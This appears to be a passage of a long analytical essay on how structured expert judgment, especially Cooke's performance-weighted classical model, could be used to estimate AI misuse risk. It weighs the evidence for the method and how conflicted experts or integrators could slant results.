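Nuclear regulators face a milder version of the problem and so have a partial answer. The 2012 guidelines describe a Level 3 or 4 study for a whole region, with quicker Level 2 studies to adapt it to each site. An AI version could take two years to estimate the inputs that change slowly, such as how many criminal groups exist, what they want and how much damage an attack does. A small team could then take a few weeks to update the inputs that depend on the newest model. But the quick part would contain the numbers that a developer most wants to influence,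 and it would get the least scrutiny.

The Swiss refinement also shows how such a division can go wrong. Its managers judged one part stable early on, but that part produced much of the change. AI could similarly change the "slow" inputs, for instance by drawing in thousands of people who couldn't have attacked a company before. The small team would therefore need the power to reopen the larger study.

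### The integrator's power

One fair objection is that the procedure moves the problem from many experts to one integrator, who decides which experts take part, what feedback they see and how to combine their models. The Swiss integrators had to simplify one team's logic tree because the computers could not handle it. The project also tested the effect of different choices with a simplified version of the old source model, although ENSI wanted the full new one. This affected what the experts learned about their own inputs. In its review of the 1997 report, the National Research Council stressed that a study's quality depends on a wise choice of experts and skilful facilitation, which means that a bad or biased integrator can do a lot of harm.

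The integrator could shift a result by adjusting the weights, without overruling anyone. In the ransom example, suppose the logic tree for each of the four steps has branches at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Changing the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers the average for each step from 0.5 to 0.46. This brings the expected harm below the threshold, as one slanted expert in five could.

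As a safeguard, the integrator must publish a reason for every branch and weight, and reviewers attend the workshops. In Switzerland, the reviewers made 396 comments. In 2009 and 2011 they asked in writing for a new elicitation, so the managers could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

This protects well against leaving out a model or skipping a step, but less well against slightly slanted weights. Reviewers who follow the 2012 guidelines check whether a weight has a reasonable justification, so they may accept either 0.3 or 0.4 for the same weight. Reviewers also cannot see all of the work. ENSI complained that some of the Swiss research took place outside the workshops, and the project declined its request for an independent check of the final calculations with different software.

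Reviewers can have ties of their own. One of ENSI's four reviewers worked at ETH Zurich, which houses the Swiss Seismological Service, whose model ENSI later adopted. There is no sign that this affected the decision, and Switzerland has few earthquake specialists to choose from. An AI regulator would also have difficulty finding specialists without such ties.

The Swiss reviewers finally gained influence because they advised a regulator with the power to refuse the result. The project's managers had turned down the reviewers' requests for years, but they had to comply with the order of May 2016. An AI developer that invites reviewers to every meeting but keeps the final decision on both the estimate and the release can answer all their comments without changing anything.

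## Performance weighting and the evidence for it

An integrator who sets weights by judgement can slant them slightly, and reviewers will struggle to prove it. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed calculating the weights instead. Experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and a formula converts their results into weights. Cooke named the method the classical model because it scores experts with a classical statistical test. Analysts have since used it to assess nuclear accidents, volcanoes, flood defences and contaminated food.

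### Scoring an expert's calibration

In the ransom example, a target question might be how many attackers will use the new AI model next year. A seed question might be how many ransom attacks the police in one country recorded last year, if they haven't published the figure yet. For every question, each expert gives three numbers: a low value that the true answer has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 95 percent chance of falling below.

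The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers to a long list of questions should fall into the intervals in these proportions:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts where the true answers to the N seed questions fell and writes the shares as s₁ to s₄. This statistic measures how far they are from the expected shares:

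T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If an expert's probabilities are right, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such gaps get by chance. The calibration score is the probability, under that distribution, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. A score near zero means chance alone would rarely produce such a poor match.

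Suppose two experts answer the same ten seed questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% point | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5% point and the median | 5 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95% point | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% point | 0 | 3 |
| T | 2.11 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.002 |

The calculations are:

- Expert A: T = 20 × [2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.45)] = 2.11
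- Expert B: T = 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45)] = 15.0

Expert B is overconfident. The truth should fall outside a 90 percent range about once in ten questions, but it fell outside B's six times. This is common. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts in professional studies failed the test at the usual 5 percent level.

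With only ten seed questions, luck can change an expert's score a lot. The highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one true answer falls in each outer interval and four fall in each inner one. If the answer above the 95% point had fallen below the 5% point instead, that expert's score would have been 0.30.

The score also doesn't depend on how far an estimate is from the true value, so a near miss counts the same as a large one. In a study of Dutch office rents, the equally weighted combination of the experts scored poorly because only 4 of 16 true rents were above its medians. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) points out that those medians were still slightly closer to the true rents than the medians of the performance-weighted combination.

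### Information, the cutoff and the weights

Calibration alone would give experts little reason to commit themselves, so the classical model also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the experts' numbers and the true answer, and usually extends it by a tenth at each end. The information score compares the expert's curve with one that spreads belief evenly over this whole range:

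I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the range that interval i covers. If the range runs from 0 to 1,000 attackers, an expert who answers 100, 200 and 400 scores 0.88, and one who answers 100, 300 and 700 scores 0.29. The analyst averages these scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight, before the analyst scales the weights to add up to 1, is:

- calibration × information, if the calibration score is at or above a cutoff
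- zero, if it is below the cutoff

Software chooses the cutoff by trying different values. It scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the combination with the highest product of calibration and information. The final estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability curves.

Calibration usually determines the weights, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Expert A's calibration score is about 300 times Expert B's. If their information scores are equal, A gets 99.7 percent of the weight. Even if B's information score were three times A's, A would get about 99 percent.

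Suppose A expects 100 attackers a year and B expects 500. Equal weights give an average of 300 attackers and an expected harm of about $188 million, well above the company's $100 million threshold. Performance weights give about 101 attackers and $63 million, so the company can release the model.

In real panels, too, one expert often receives all the weight, as happened in 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. They advise telling clients that a weight of zero doesn't mean an expert is worthless, only that others had already contributed the same knowledge. That explanation may fit an expert who came a close second, but it hardly fits one like B.

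Cooke and Goossens want everyone involved to commit to the method before seeing its results. But they see no scientific objection if a client prefers equal weights, as long as the equally weighted combination is acceptably calibrated. A client who sees both results before choosing can pick the one they like better.

### Choosing the seed questions

Performance weighting makes sense only if experts who do well on the seeds also do well on the targets. Cooke and Goossens report that success on general knowledge questions doesn't predict success in an expert's own field, so the seeds have to come from that field. In a study of Dutch flood defences, the seeds were comparisons of predicted and measured water levels about 2 metres above the baseline. The targets were the same comparisons for the dangerous levels, those above 3.5 metres.

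Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, used past changes in food prices as seeds and future changes as targets. The weighted median forecast of their ten specialists was a rise in food prices of 6.1 percent by June 2020 if Britain left the European Union with a trade deal, and 22.5 percent if it left without one. The forecasts assumed that Britain would leave in March 2019, but it left later, so nobody could properly score them. Forecasts of targets often cannot be scored, which is why most tests of the classical model use only seeds.

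In an early study of space debris, experts answered seed questions about how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. They didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random. Their scores therefore revealed little about how well they could forecast debris over the following decade.

### Results on the same seeds

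Paying clients commissioned all 45 studies in the Delft database, which involved 521 experts. In 44 of the studies, the performance-weighted combination scored higher than the equally weighted one on the product of calibration and information. The exception was a panel on the toxicity of ammonia.

This is weak evidence for the method, because each combination was tested on the same seeds that were used to set its weights, and the software had chosen the cutoff to maximise the same product. The separate information and calibration scores are more revealing. Performance weighting gave the higher information score in 42 studies but the higher calibration score in only 30. Calibration was tied in five and worse in ten. So even on the seeds used to set the weights, the method's most consistent benefit was narrower ranges.

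### Tests on other seeds

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights, and whether it encourages experts to be honest. To test performance, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

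Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but argued that removing one seed question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Removing a question that an expert got wrong raises the expert's score, which gives the expert extra influence over the prediction for that question. Suppose an expert's quantiles divide the possible values for each question into four ranges, and the true answers to ten seed questions fall 2, 4, 4 and 0 times in those ranges, from lowest to highest. The expert's calibration score is 0.71 if the analyst removes a question from the lowest range, but 0.25 if the analyst removes one from the range just below the median. The expert therefore has nearly three times as much weight in predicting the first question, which they missed, as in predicting the second.

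Cooke instead divided the seeds of 13 larger studies in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Colson and Cooke studied 33 newer panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights on 80 percent of the seeds, tested them on the remaining 20 percent, and averaged the results over every possible split of that size. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the same test to 49 panels.

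| Test | How it separates the seeds | Wins for performance weighting | Odds of doing at least as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Leaves out one at a time | 9 of 14 | 1 in 5 |
| Cooke | Halves | 20 of 26 | 1 in 200 |
| Colson and Cooke | 80 and 20 percent | 26 of 33 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80 and 20 percent | 42 of 49 | 1 in 5.5 million |

Calculating the odds as if each contest were a separate coin toss makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because Cooke's 26 contests came from 13 studies and the 49 panels include the earlier 33.

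*The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014) tested the older Delft studies on all possible splits. Colson and Cooke report that the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, but 74 percent is still a substantial lead.

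Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng removed one seed at a time, as Clemen had, and found a significant benefit from performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant benefit when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original database. Most of the favourable tests come from Cooke and people who have worked with Cooke, whose reputations are tied to the method. But they have published the data, so sceptics can run their own tests.

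### What the weighting improves

On seed questions that weren't used to set the weights, performance weighting produces narrower ranges than equal weighting but somewhat lower calibration scores. Its average calibration score across the 49 panels was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide.

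Whether the narrower range from performance weighting is worth the trade depends on the decision. A company planning next year's insurance budget may prefer it, but a regulator worried about a rare catastrophe may prefer the wider range from equal weighting. The extra width often lies in the extremes, which can account for most of the expected harm.

The gain in accuracy is smaller. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel. The simple average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted curve, and 1.46 times as far as the median of the equally weighted curve. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole probability curves instead of single numbers. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12 percent, and this was apparently measured on the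 same seed questions used to set the weights.

One of their examples shows why combining curves helps so much. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both combined curves were close to 200. Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that extreme errors are so common in experts' single-number forecasts that averaging them may not settle on any value.

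Averaging the ends of experts' ranges causes a different problem. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which neither of them thinks likely. In 18 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, ranges made this way failed the calibration test at the 5 percent level. The IDEA panel in the backup example averaged its ranges this way, so its final range of 31 to 61 may be too narrow.

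### Skill or luck?

Equal weighting would be the natural choice if the differences in experts' scores were just noise. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they were by scrambling each panel 1,000 times, giving each scrambled "expert" one answer to every question, taken at random from the real experts. If luck explained the differences, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of its scrambled versions. Luck alone would be expected to produce only two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

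The scrambling test is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across a set of seeds, but it can't show that they are also better on the targets, which may be harder or of a different kind. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, found in 6,761 forecasts that differences between questions explained more of the variation in performance than differences between experts. An analyst who picks unrepresentative seeds could therefore lose more accuracy than the weighting gains.

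Older research on forecasting is another reason to expect only modest gains from performance weighting. According to the review by McAndrew and colleagues, sophisticated ways of combining forecasts have done only marginally better than weighting them equally.

### When one surprise affects many seeds

The calibration score assumes that the seeds are independent, but analysts often choose similar ones. Suppose the ten seeds are the numbers of ransom attacks last year in ten European countries, and police unexpectedly broke up the largest gang. All ten numbers will be lower than expected. An expert who was sensibly uncertain about each country will appear to have made ten separate mistakes, even though a single event caused them all.

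Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, measured this effect with simulated experts whose probabilities were exactly right. With ten independent seeds, about 3 percent of them scored below 0.05, compared with 14 percent when the ten seeds were strongly related. Adding strongly related seeds increased the effect because the formula treated each one as new evidence. With 100 of them, 68 percent of the experts scored below 0.05.

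The simplest of Calleo's corrections replaces N in the formula for T with the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. If the ten seeds in the two-expert example carry only as much information as five independent ones, both values of T halve. Expert A's score rises from 0.55 to 0.79 and Expert B's from 0.002 to 0.057. A then has about 14 times B's weight instead of 300 times.

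In three real studies, Calleo estimated that the 21 seeds on political violence were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, the 18 on terrorism to about 13, and the 20 on oil and growth to about 11. Correcting for this changed some experts' weights, but most experts on each panel remained badly calibrated. Calleo also recalculated 45 published studies, assuming that each study's seeds were equivalent to half as many independent ones. In 44 percent of the studies, more than 5 percent of the total weight moved between experts, and in 9 percent a different expert received the most weight.

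Choosing the size of the correction takes judgement. Nobody can fully tell from one set of answers whether the experts shared a bias or the outcomes surprised them all, and Calleo's results for individual experts changed with the assumptions about which seeds were related. The usual software already has a setting that makes the same adjustment. Calleo wants analysts to estimate the setting's value and report how they did so, because otherwise they could tune it to get the result they want.

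The correction makes the scores fairer, but it did not improve forecasts in the simulations. The uncorrected method penalised some good experts too heavily, but most of those it penalised deserved it. The cutoff mattered more than the correction. Performance weighting reduced forecast errors by 16 to 19 percent compared with equal weighting when there was no cutoff, but adding one left the results between 6 percent better and 1 percent worse, because nearly all the weight went to one or two people. The experts were simulated, so these figures may not carry over to real panels. But Cooke notes that Aspinall, one of the method's most experienced users, prefers a cutoff low enough for every expert to keep some weight, and that this has worked well in practice.

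Related seeds also weaken the evidence from split samples. If one surprise affects the seeds on both sides of the split, an expert who happened to foresee it will do well on both, and a single success will look like lasting skill.

### Ice sheets and sea level

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the most uncertain part of long-range sea-level forecasts, because computer models still represent the loss of ice into the sea poorly. Jonathan Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and two colleagues therefore used the classical model in estimates published in 2019. For 2°C of warming, the expert panel's combined median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 26 centimetres, with a 5 percent chance of more than 81. For 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178 centimetres.

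Cooke and colleagues analysed a dataset containing 20 experts and 16 seeds from this project. The team spent more time agreeing on the seeds than producing them. With equal weights, each expert would have supplied 5 percent of the result. Performance weighting concentrated the influence in far fewer people, and small changes in the seeds changed who those people were.

Cooke and colleagues showed this by recalculating the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 seed questions. Twelve experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven had all the weight with some sets of seeds and none with others. Leaving out three seeds could therefore change which single expert determined the forecast. The published estimates did not use a reduced set, so they may be steadier than this suggests. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests on split seeds support performance weighting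 as a method but can't validate a particular weighted result.

This matters most for the extremes, which determine how high to build a sea wall. Suppose one of 20 experts gives a 10 percent chance of a sea-level rise above two metres, and the others give no chance. With equal weights, the probability is 0.5 percent. If a single expert gets all the weight, it is 10 percent or zero, depending on the expert.

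### Foodborne disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that contaminated food caused about 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths in 2010. The same germs can also reach people through water, soil, animals or other people, and medical records seldom show which route an infection took. The WHO therefore asked experts to estimate what share of each disease's cases came through each route in each region.

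The project was exceptionally large, with 72 experts on 134 overlapping panels. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues assessed the experts' performance in 2016. The panels had 13 members on average and used 10 to 15 seed questions. Individual experts were generally less well calibrated than in other studies. Equal weighting raised calibration to an acceptable level, because averaging the curves of overconfident people who disagree produces a wide curve that is more likely to contain the truth. The resulting ranges were not very informative, but performance weighting narrowed them while keeping calibration acceptable.

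Three smaller panels in the Delft database show how large the differences can be. Campylobacter is a bacterium that people often catch from chicken.

| Panel | Calibration: performance weights | Calibration: equal weights | Information: performance weights | Information: equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campylobacter in the Netherlands, 12 experts | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.20 |
| SARS, 9 experts | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.34 | 0.60 |
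| Dutch flood defences, 17 experts | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

In both health panels, equal weighting was already well calibrated, and performance weighting mainly added information. The flood panel supports the method more strongly, because the equally weighted combination was poorly calibrated and performance weighting largely corrected it, though it somewhat widened the ranges. All these scores come from the same seed questions that set the weights, so they probably overstate the benefit of performance weighting. In the Campylobacter panel, one expert out of twelve received all the weight after ten seed questions, so that expert's answers alone determined the results for all 88 target questions.

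## Whether performance weighting catches a motivated expert

If the one expert who decided the Campylobacter panel's results had wanted a particular answer, nobody else's judgement would have diluted it. Someone who trusts the method could reply that the seeds would have given such a person away. Spelled out, the argument is:

- Seed questions reveal an expert's habits, including exaggeration and wishful thinking.
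- The same habits govern the expert's answers to the target questions.
- An expert who distorts answers will therefore do badly on the seeds, get little weight and hardly affect the result.

Seeds show overconfidence, and they might expose a person whose optimism about AI colours every answer about it. But the claim that experts bring the same habits to the targets is weak. In the ransom example, nothing happens to the company if an expert correctly states how many attacks the police recorded last year, but a release may depend on the same expert's estimate of how much AI will help attackers. An expert can answer the seeds honestly, earn a high weight and then slant only the target answer. The tests on split seeds can't rule this out, because they only compare performance on some seeds with performance on others.

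### A shaded answer with a high weight

Suppose two experts estimate the chance that criminals will use a new AI model to cause a disaster costing 50 billion dollars. Both privately believe that it is 1 percent. One is well calibrated but works for the developer and reports 0.1 percent. The other is poorly calibrated and honestly reports 1 percent. Give them the weights that Experts A and B earned on their ten seeds, 99.7 and 0.3 percent:

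- Equal weighting: 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.55%
- Performance weighting: 0.997 × 0.1% + 0.003 × 1% = 0.103%

The expected harm is 275 million dollars with equal weights and about 51 million with performance weights. If the threshold is 100 million, equal weighting would stop the release despite the false answer, but performance weighting would allow it.

The result reverses if the poorly calibrated expert is the one with the motive.

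| Who reports 0.1% instead of 1% | Equal weighting | Performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 1% |
| The well-calibrated expert | 0.55% | 0.103% |
| The poorly calibrated expert | 0.55% | 0.997% |

If motive is unrelated to calibration, the two bad cases are equally likely, and performance weighting averages 0.55 percent across them, the same as equal weighting. The average distortion is unchanged, but in each case it is either almost total or almost zero. Performance weighting would reduce the distortion if people who slant their answers tended to be poor judges of uncertainty, and increase it if they tended to be good ones. An increase is plausible for AI, because the people who have tested a model most are usually paid by its developer.

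### Stock analysts and their two kinds of answer

Finance offers a field test of whether people who are honest on checkable questions stay honest on questions that are harder to check. Investment banks earn fees by underwriting, which means helping a company sell new shares. They also employ analysts who publish earnings forecasts for the company and advise investors whether to buy its shares. The company reports its earnings within months, so anyone can score an earnings forecast. A buy recommendation is harder to score, and the company cares about it a great deal.

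Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, compared analysts at the underwriting banks with analysts elsewhere. The underwriters' analysts did not generally forecast higher earnings for the current or following year, but their long-term growth forecasts and recommendations were significantly more favourable. An investor who had weighted the analysts by the accuracy of their earnings forecasts would have had no reason to give the conflicted ones less weight.

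This doesn't prove slanting. A company may choose the bank whose analyst already likes it, the gap in growth forecasts averaged only 0.56 percent, and investors who followed the conflicted analysts' advice did no worse. But investors did seem to suspect slanting. When an underwriter's analyst said "hold", the share price fell further than when an independent analyst did, as if investors took the word to mean "sell".

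Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, separated sincere optimism from strategy by comparing the same analyst's stock recommendation and earnings forecast for the same company. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both. But among the underwriters' analysts, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative earnings forecasts. Independent analysts did not show this pattern. The likely explanation is that managers want both a glowing recommendation and a low earnings forecast that the company can beat. The final version of the study, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), reports that this slanting was related to measures of how misaligned an analyst's incentives were.

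So even the scored answers had stakes, which happened to push them the other way. Analysts may also hold more accurate views than they publish. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites earlier findings that analysts issue overly optimistic recommendations to the public while giving useful information to fund managers they know.

Skill, however, did carry over. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite two studies in which analysts with more accurate earnings forecasts also made more profitable recommendations, at least for companies whose share price depends on earnings. A score might also have caught part of the slant. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) found that analysts who used this strategy made less accurate forecasts for the companies concerned, although it helped them keep their jobs. None of these studies combined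 experts into a panel, so they are only loosely comparable to performance weighting. But they are the best evidence available on the claim that habits carry over, and they support it much better for competence than for honesty.

### What a scoring rule pays for

A scoring rule rates or pays an expert by comparing a stated probability with what happened. Statisticians call the rule proper if experts get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. One common rule charges the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an expert who believes *p* and reports *r*, the expected extra charge for misreporting is:

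(r − p)²

The expert who believes 1 percent and reports 0.1 percent incurs an expected extra charge of (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081. If a full point costs 10,000 dollars, the lie costs 81 cents. A logarithmic rule, which penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily, would raise the cost to about 141 dollars. An employee whose shares would gain far more than that from the release would still profit from lying under either rule. Both figures also assume that someone will eventually score the question; otherwise the expert pays nothing for lying.

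*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to restore honesty when the expert has a stake in the decision. In its running example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and will otherwise rent a banquet hall owned by a relative of the weather forecaster. An ordinary scoring rule fails because the forecaster gains by stating a chance of rain above the mayor's threshold for renting the hall. Boutilier's remedy is to compensate the forecaster for giving up the kickback, with a payment that forms a proper scoring rule when added to the forecaster's private benefit.

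This requires the mayor to know how large the kickback is. If the mayor knows only roughly, no payment guarantees honesty in general, though Boutilier shows that the mayor can limit misreporting by making it most costly near the threshold. An AI developer would have to pay its own staff whenever it delayed a release, and the staff would have a reason to exaggerate what the delay cost them. The model also assumes that everyone sees the outcome, such as whether it rains, whatever the mayor decides. But if a company holds back an AI model, nobody finds out what criminals would have done with it.

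Excluding everyone with a stake is also difficult, because decision makers often have to rely on interested people, particularly inside organisations, and may not know what an expert's interests are (Boutilier, 2012).

The classical model's calibration score also does not reliably reward honesty about each seed when the list of seeds is short. Nane and Cooke distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality, and Calleo notes the critics' point that the score isn't a proper scoring rule. Expert A scored 0.55, but could have raised this to the maximum of 0.83 by deliberately giving an absurdly high range for one question and an absurdly low range for another. Defenders of the method reply that honest answers score best over a long list of seeds. That may well be true, and experts may never have tried this trick, but the reply doesn't address whether experts answer honestly about the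 targets.

### A bias that the whole panel shares

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest answer. If five experts believe the value is 1 percent but report between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, no set of weights can produce more than 0.3 percent. Weights only divide influence among the experts on the panel, so they cannot remove a bias that all of them share, such as one from a common employer or blind spot.

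The combination's own calibration score will be low if the shared bias also affects answers to the seed questions. The analyst then knows that something is wrong, but not how far to adjust the answers to the target questions. If the bias affects only the target questions, the score will not reveal it.

### Making the seeds harder to play

Taking seeds from the disputed subject itself should help against wishful thinking that affects everything an expert says about that subject, for instance AI and hacking. Calleo observes that analysts usually do this already, often by using the same set of measurements for seeds and targets.

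The closest test so far used language models as the experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, July 2026) put three real models on a panel with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The panel answered 88.89 percent of the economics questions correctly when experts were weighted by their performance on economics seeds, 84.74 percent when each expert had one weight for all subjects, and 67.41 percent with equal weights. So seeds from the right subject do identify an expert who is bad at that subject. But the corrupted experts also got the economics seeds wrong. The experiment did not include an expert who answered those seeds correctly and then shaded the answer to one economics question on which a decision depended. Such an expert would have kept a high weight.

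Hiding which questions are seeds addresses this problem more directly. An organiser could ask for forecasts of next quarter's ransom attacks in ten countries without saying which two countries' figures go into the risk model. An expert who wants to lower the modelled risk would then have to shade all ten forecasts and accept a scoring penalty on the eight that serve only as seeds. But many targets are easy to recognise. The organiser clearly won't be scoring "How likely is this model to help cause a disaster by 2050?" any time soon, and an employee who has seen the risk model knows which numbers matter.

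The organiser could also score experts on near-term questions where the developer has the same interest as in the target questions. A developer that wants to look safe will want low answers to both "How many victims will report AI-assisted attacks by June?" and "How many will there be in five years?" An expert who biases both answers downward will be given less weight once the June question is scored. An expert who answers the June question honestly but predicts a sudden drop afterwards will have to explain why.

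Performance weighting can catch a motivated expert on common events but not on rare ones. Suppose an expert correctly believes that each of 100 rare events has a 1 percent chance of happening, but answers 0.1 percent on every scored question. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the events happens, in which case the expert's record looks perfect. Two or more events would be strong evidence against the expert, but there is only about a 26 percent chance of that. The decision that depends on the risk model will also often be made before the expert's answers can be scored.

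Comparing insiders with outsiders avoids the wait, and Lin and McNichols made much the same comparison between the two groups of analysts. If the developer's staff and independent specialists agree closely on the seeds, but the staff's answers to the targets are ten times lower, the gap could easily be chance with six people on each side. If it isn't chance, either the staff's stake in the result or their private knowledge must account for most of it. Because the staff may know something the specialists don't, the gap is a reason to ask them for evidence, not to adjust their answers.

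Apart from choosing seeds by subject, these replies rest on argument rather than evidence. To test the safeguard properly, researchers would have to pay some randomly chosen experts for a particular result on the targets, score the targets later and check whether the weights had reduced the damage. The test would be cheap with questions that resolve within a few months.

### The record of AI forecasts

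A weighted panel on AI risk needs seed questions about AI, and forecasters already have a substantial record. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some specialists in the relevant risks and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known.

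Across all 38 questions, the domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, but the domain experts did better on AI. Four questions concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and progress on all of them was faster than most people expected. On average, the domain experts had given a probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The domain experts gave an 8.6 percent probability to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent.

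Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further 18 months of forecasts and found the same order. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

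So the people an organiser would naturally call good forecasters, because of their excellent records on other subjects, did worst on this one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field of AI "a forecasting anomaly" for this reason, though some of the specialists Alexander spoke to don't agree that there is a problem. The record isn't uniformly bad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in one survey with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, at 40 percent against a result of 40.7, and most of the others were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because Cybench is one of the two benchmarks that SaferAI used to estimate the risk of cyberattacks.

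There are three difficulties with using this record to set weights.

Nearly all the seed questions depend on how fast AI progressed, so anyone who expected fast progress was right about most of them at once. This may be one successful guess counted many times. Adding questions doesn't solve the problem, because in Calleo's model, if every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them gives at most about as much information as 15 independent ones.

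Weights from these seed questions would also favour people with a stake. Company leaders came closest in Todd's scoring, but they had commercial reasons to predict rapid progress whether or not they believed in it. In this period, what they wanted investors to believe turned out to be nearly right. Weighting the panel on that basis would give them more influence over the estimate of harm, which they usually have an interest in keeping low. A campaigner who has long warned that AI is moving fast would also gain influence, but would usually have an interest in a high estimate.

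The choice of seed questions can also be tuned, because it affects which forecasters get more weight. An analyst who used the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament would favour the domain experts. One who used the question about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would favour the superforecasters, whose median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram against the experts' $3.50, when the actual cost was $7.50. Either choice could pass as a fair test of forecasting about technology. The choice matters because the two groups can disagree widely about AI. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and the experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. An analyst who knows the groups' forecasts before choosing the seeds can pick ones that favour the result they want.

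### From capability to harm

Most of these questions are about what AI will be able to do. A risk model also needs estimates of what people will do with AI and how much damage will follow, and skill at forecasting capabilities may help little with those. Todd notes that most forecasters were far too cautious about capabilities but were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Someone who earned a high weight by expecting rapid progress on benchmarks might have been badly wrong about the consequences of that progress.

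The 2022 tournament is the most direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of long-run threats to humanity, and all the correlations were close to zero, so the accurate forecasters did not lean towards either high or low risk. This could mean that short-run skill is irrelevant to such estimates. It could also mean that 38 questions were too few to identify the skilled forecasters, since the participants differed little in accuracy. Either way, the result gives an organiser no basis yet for using short-run scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

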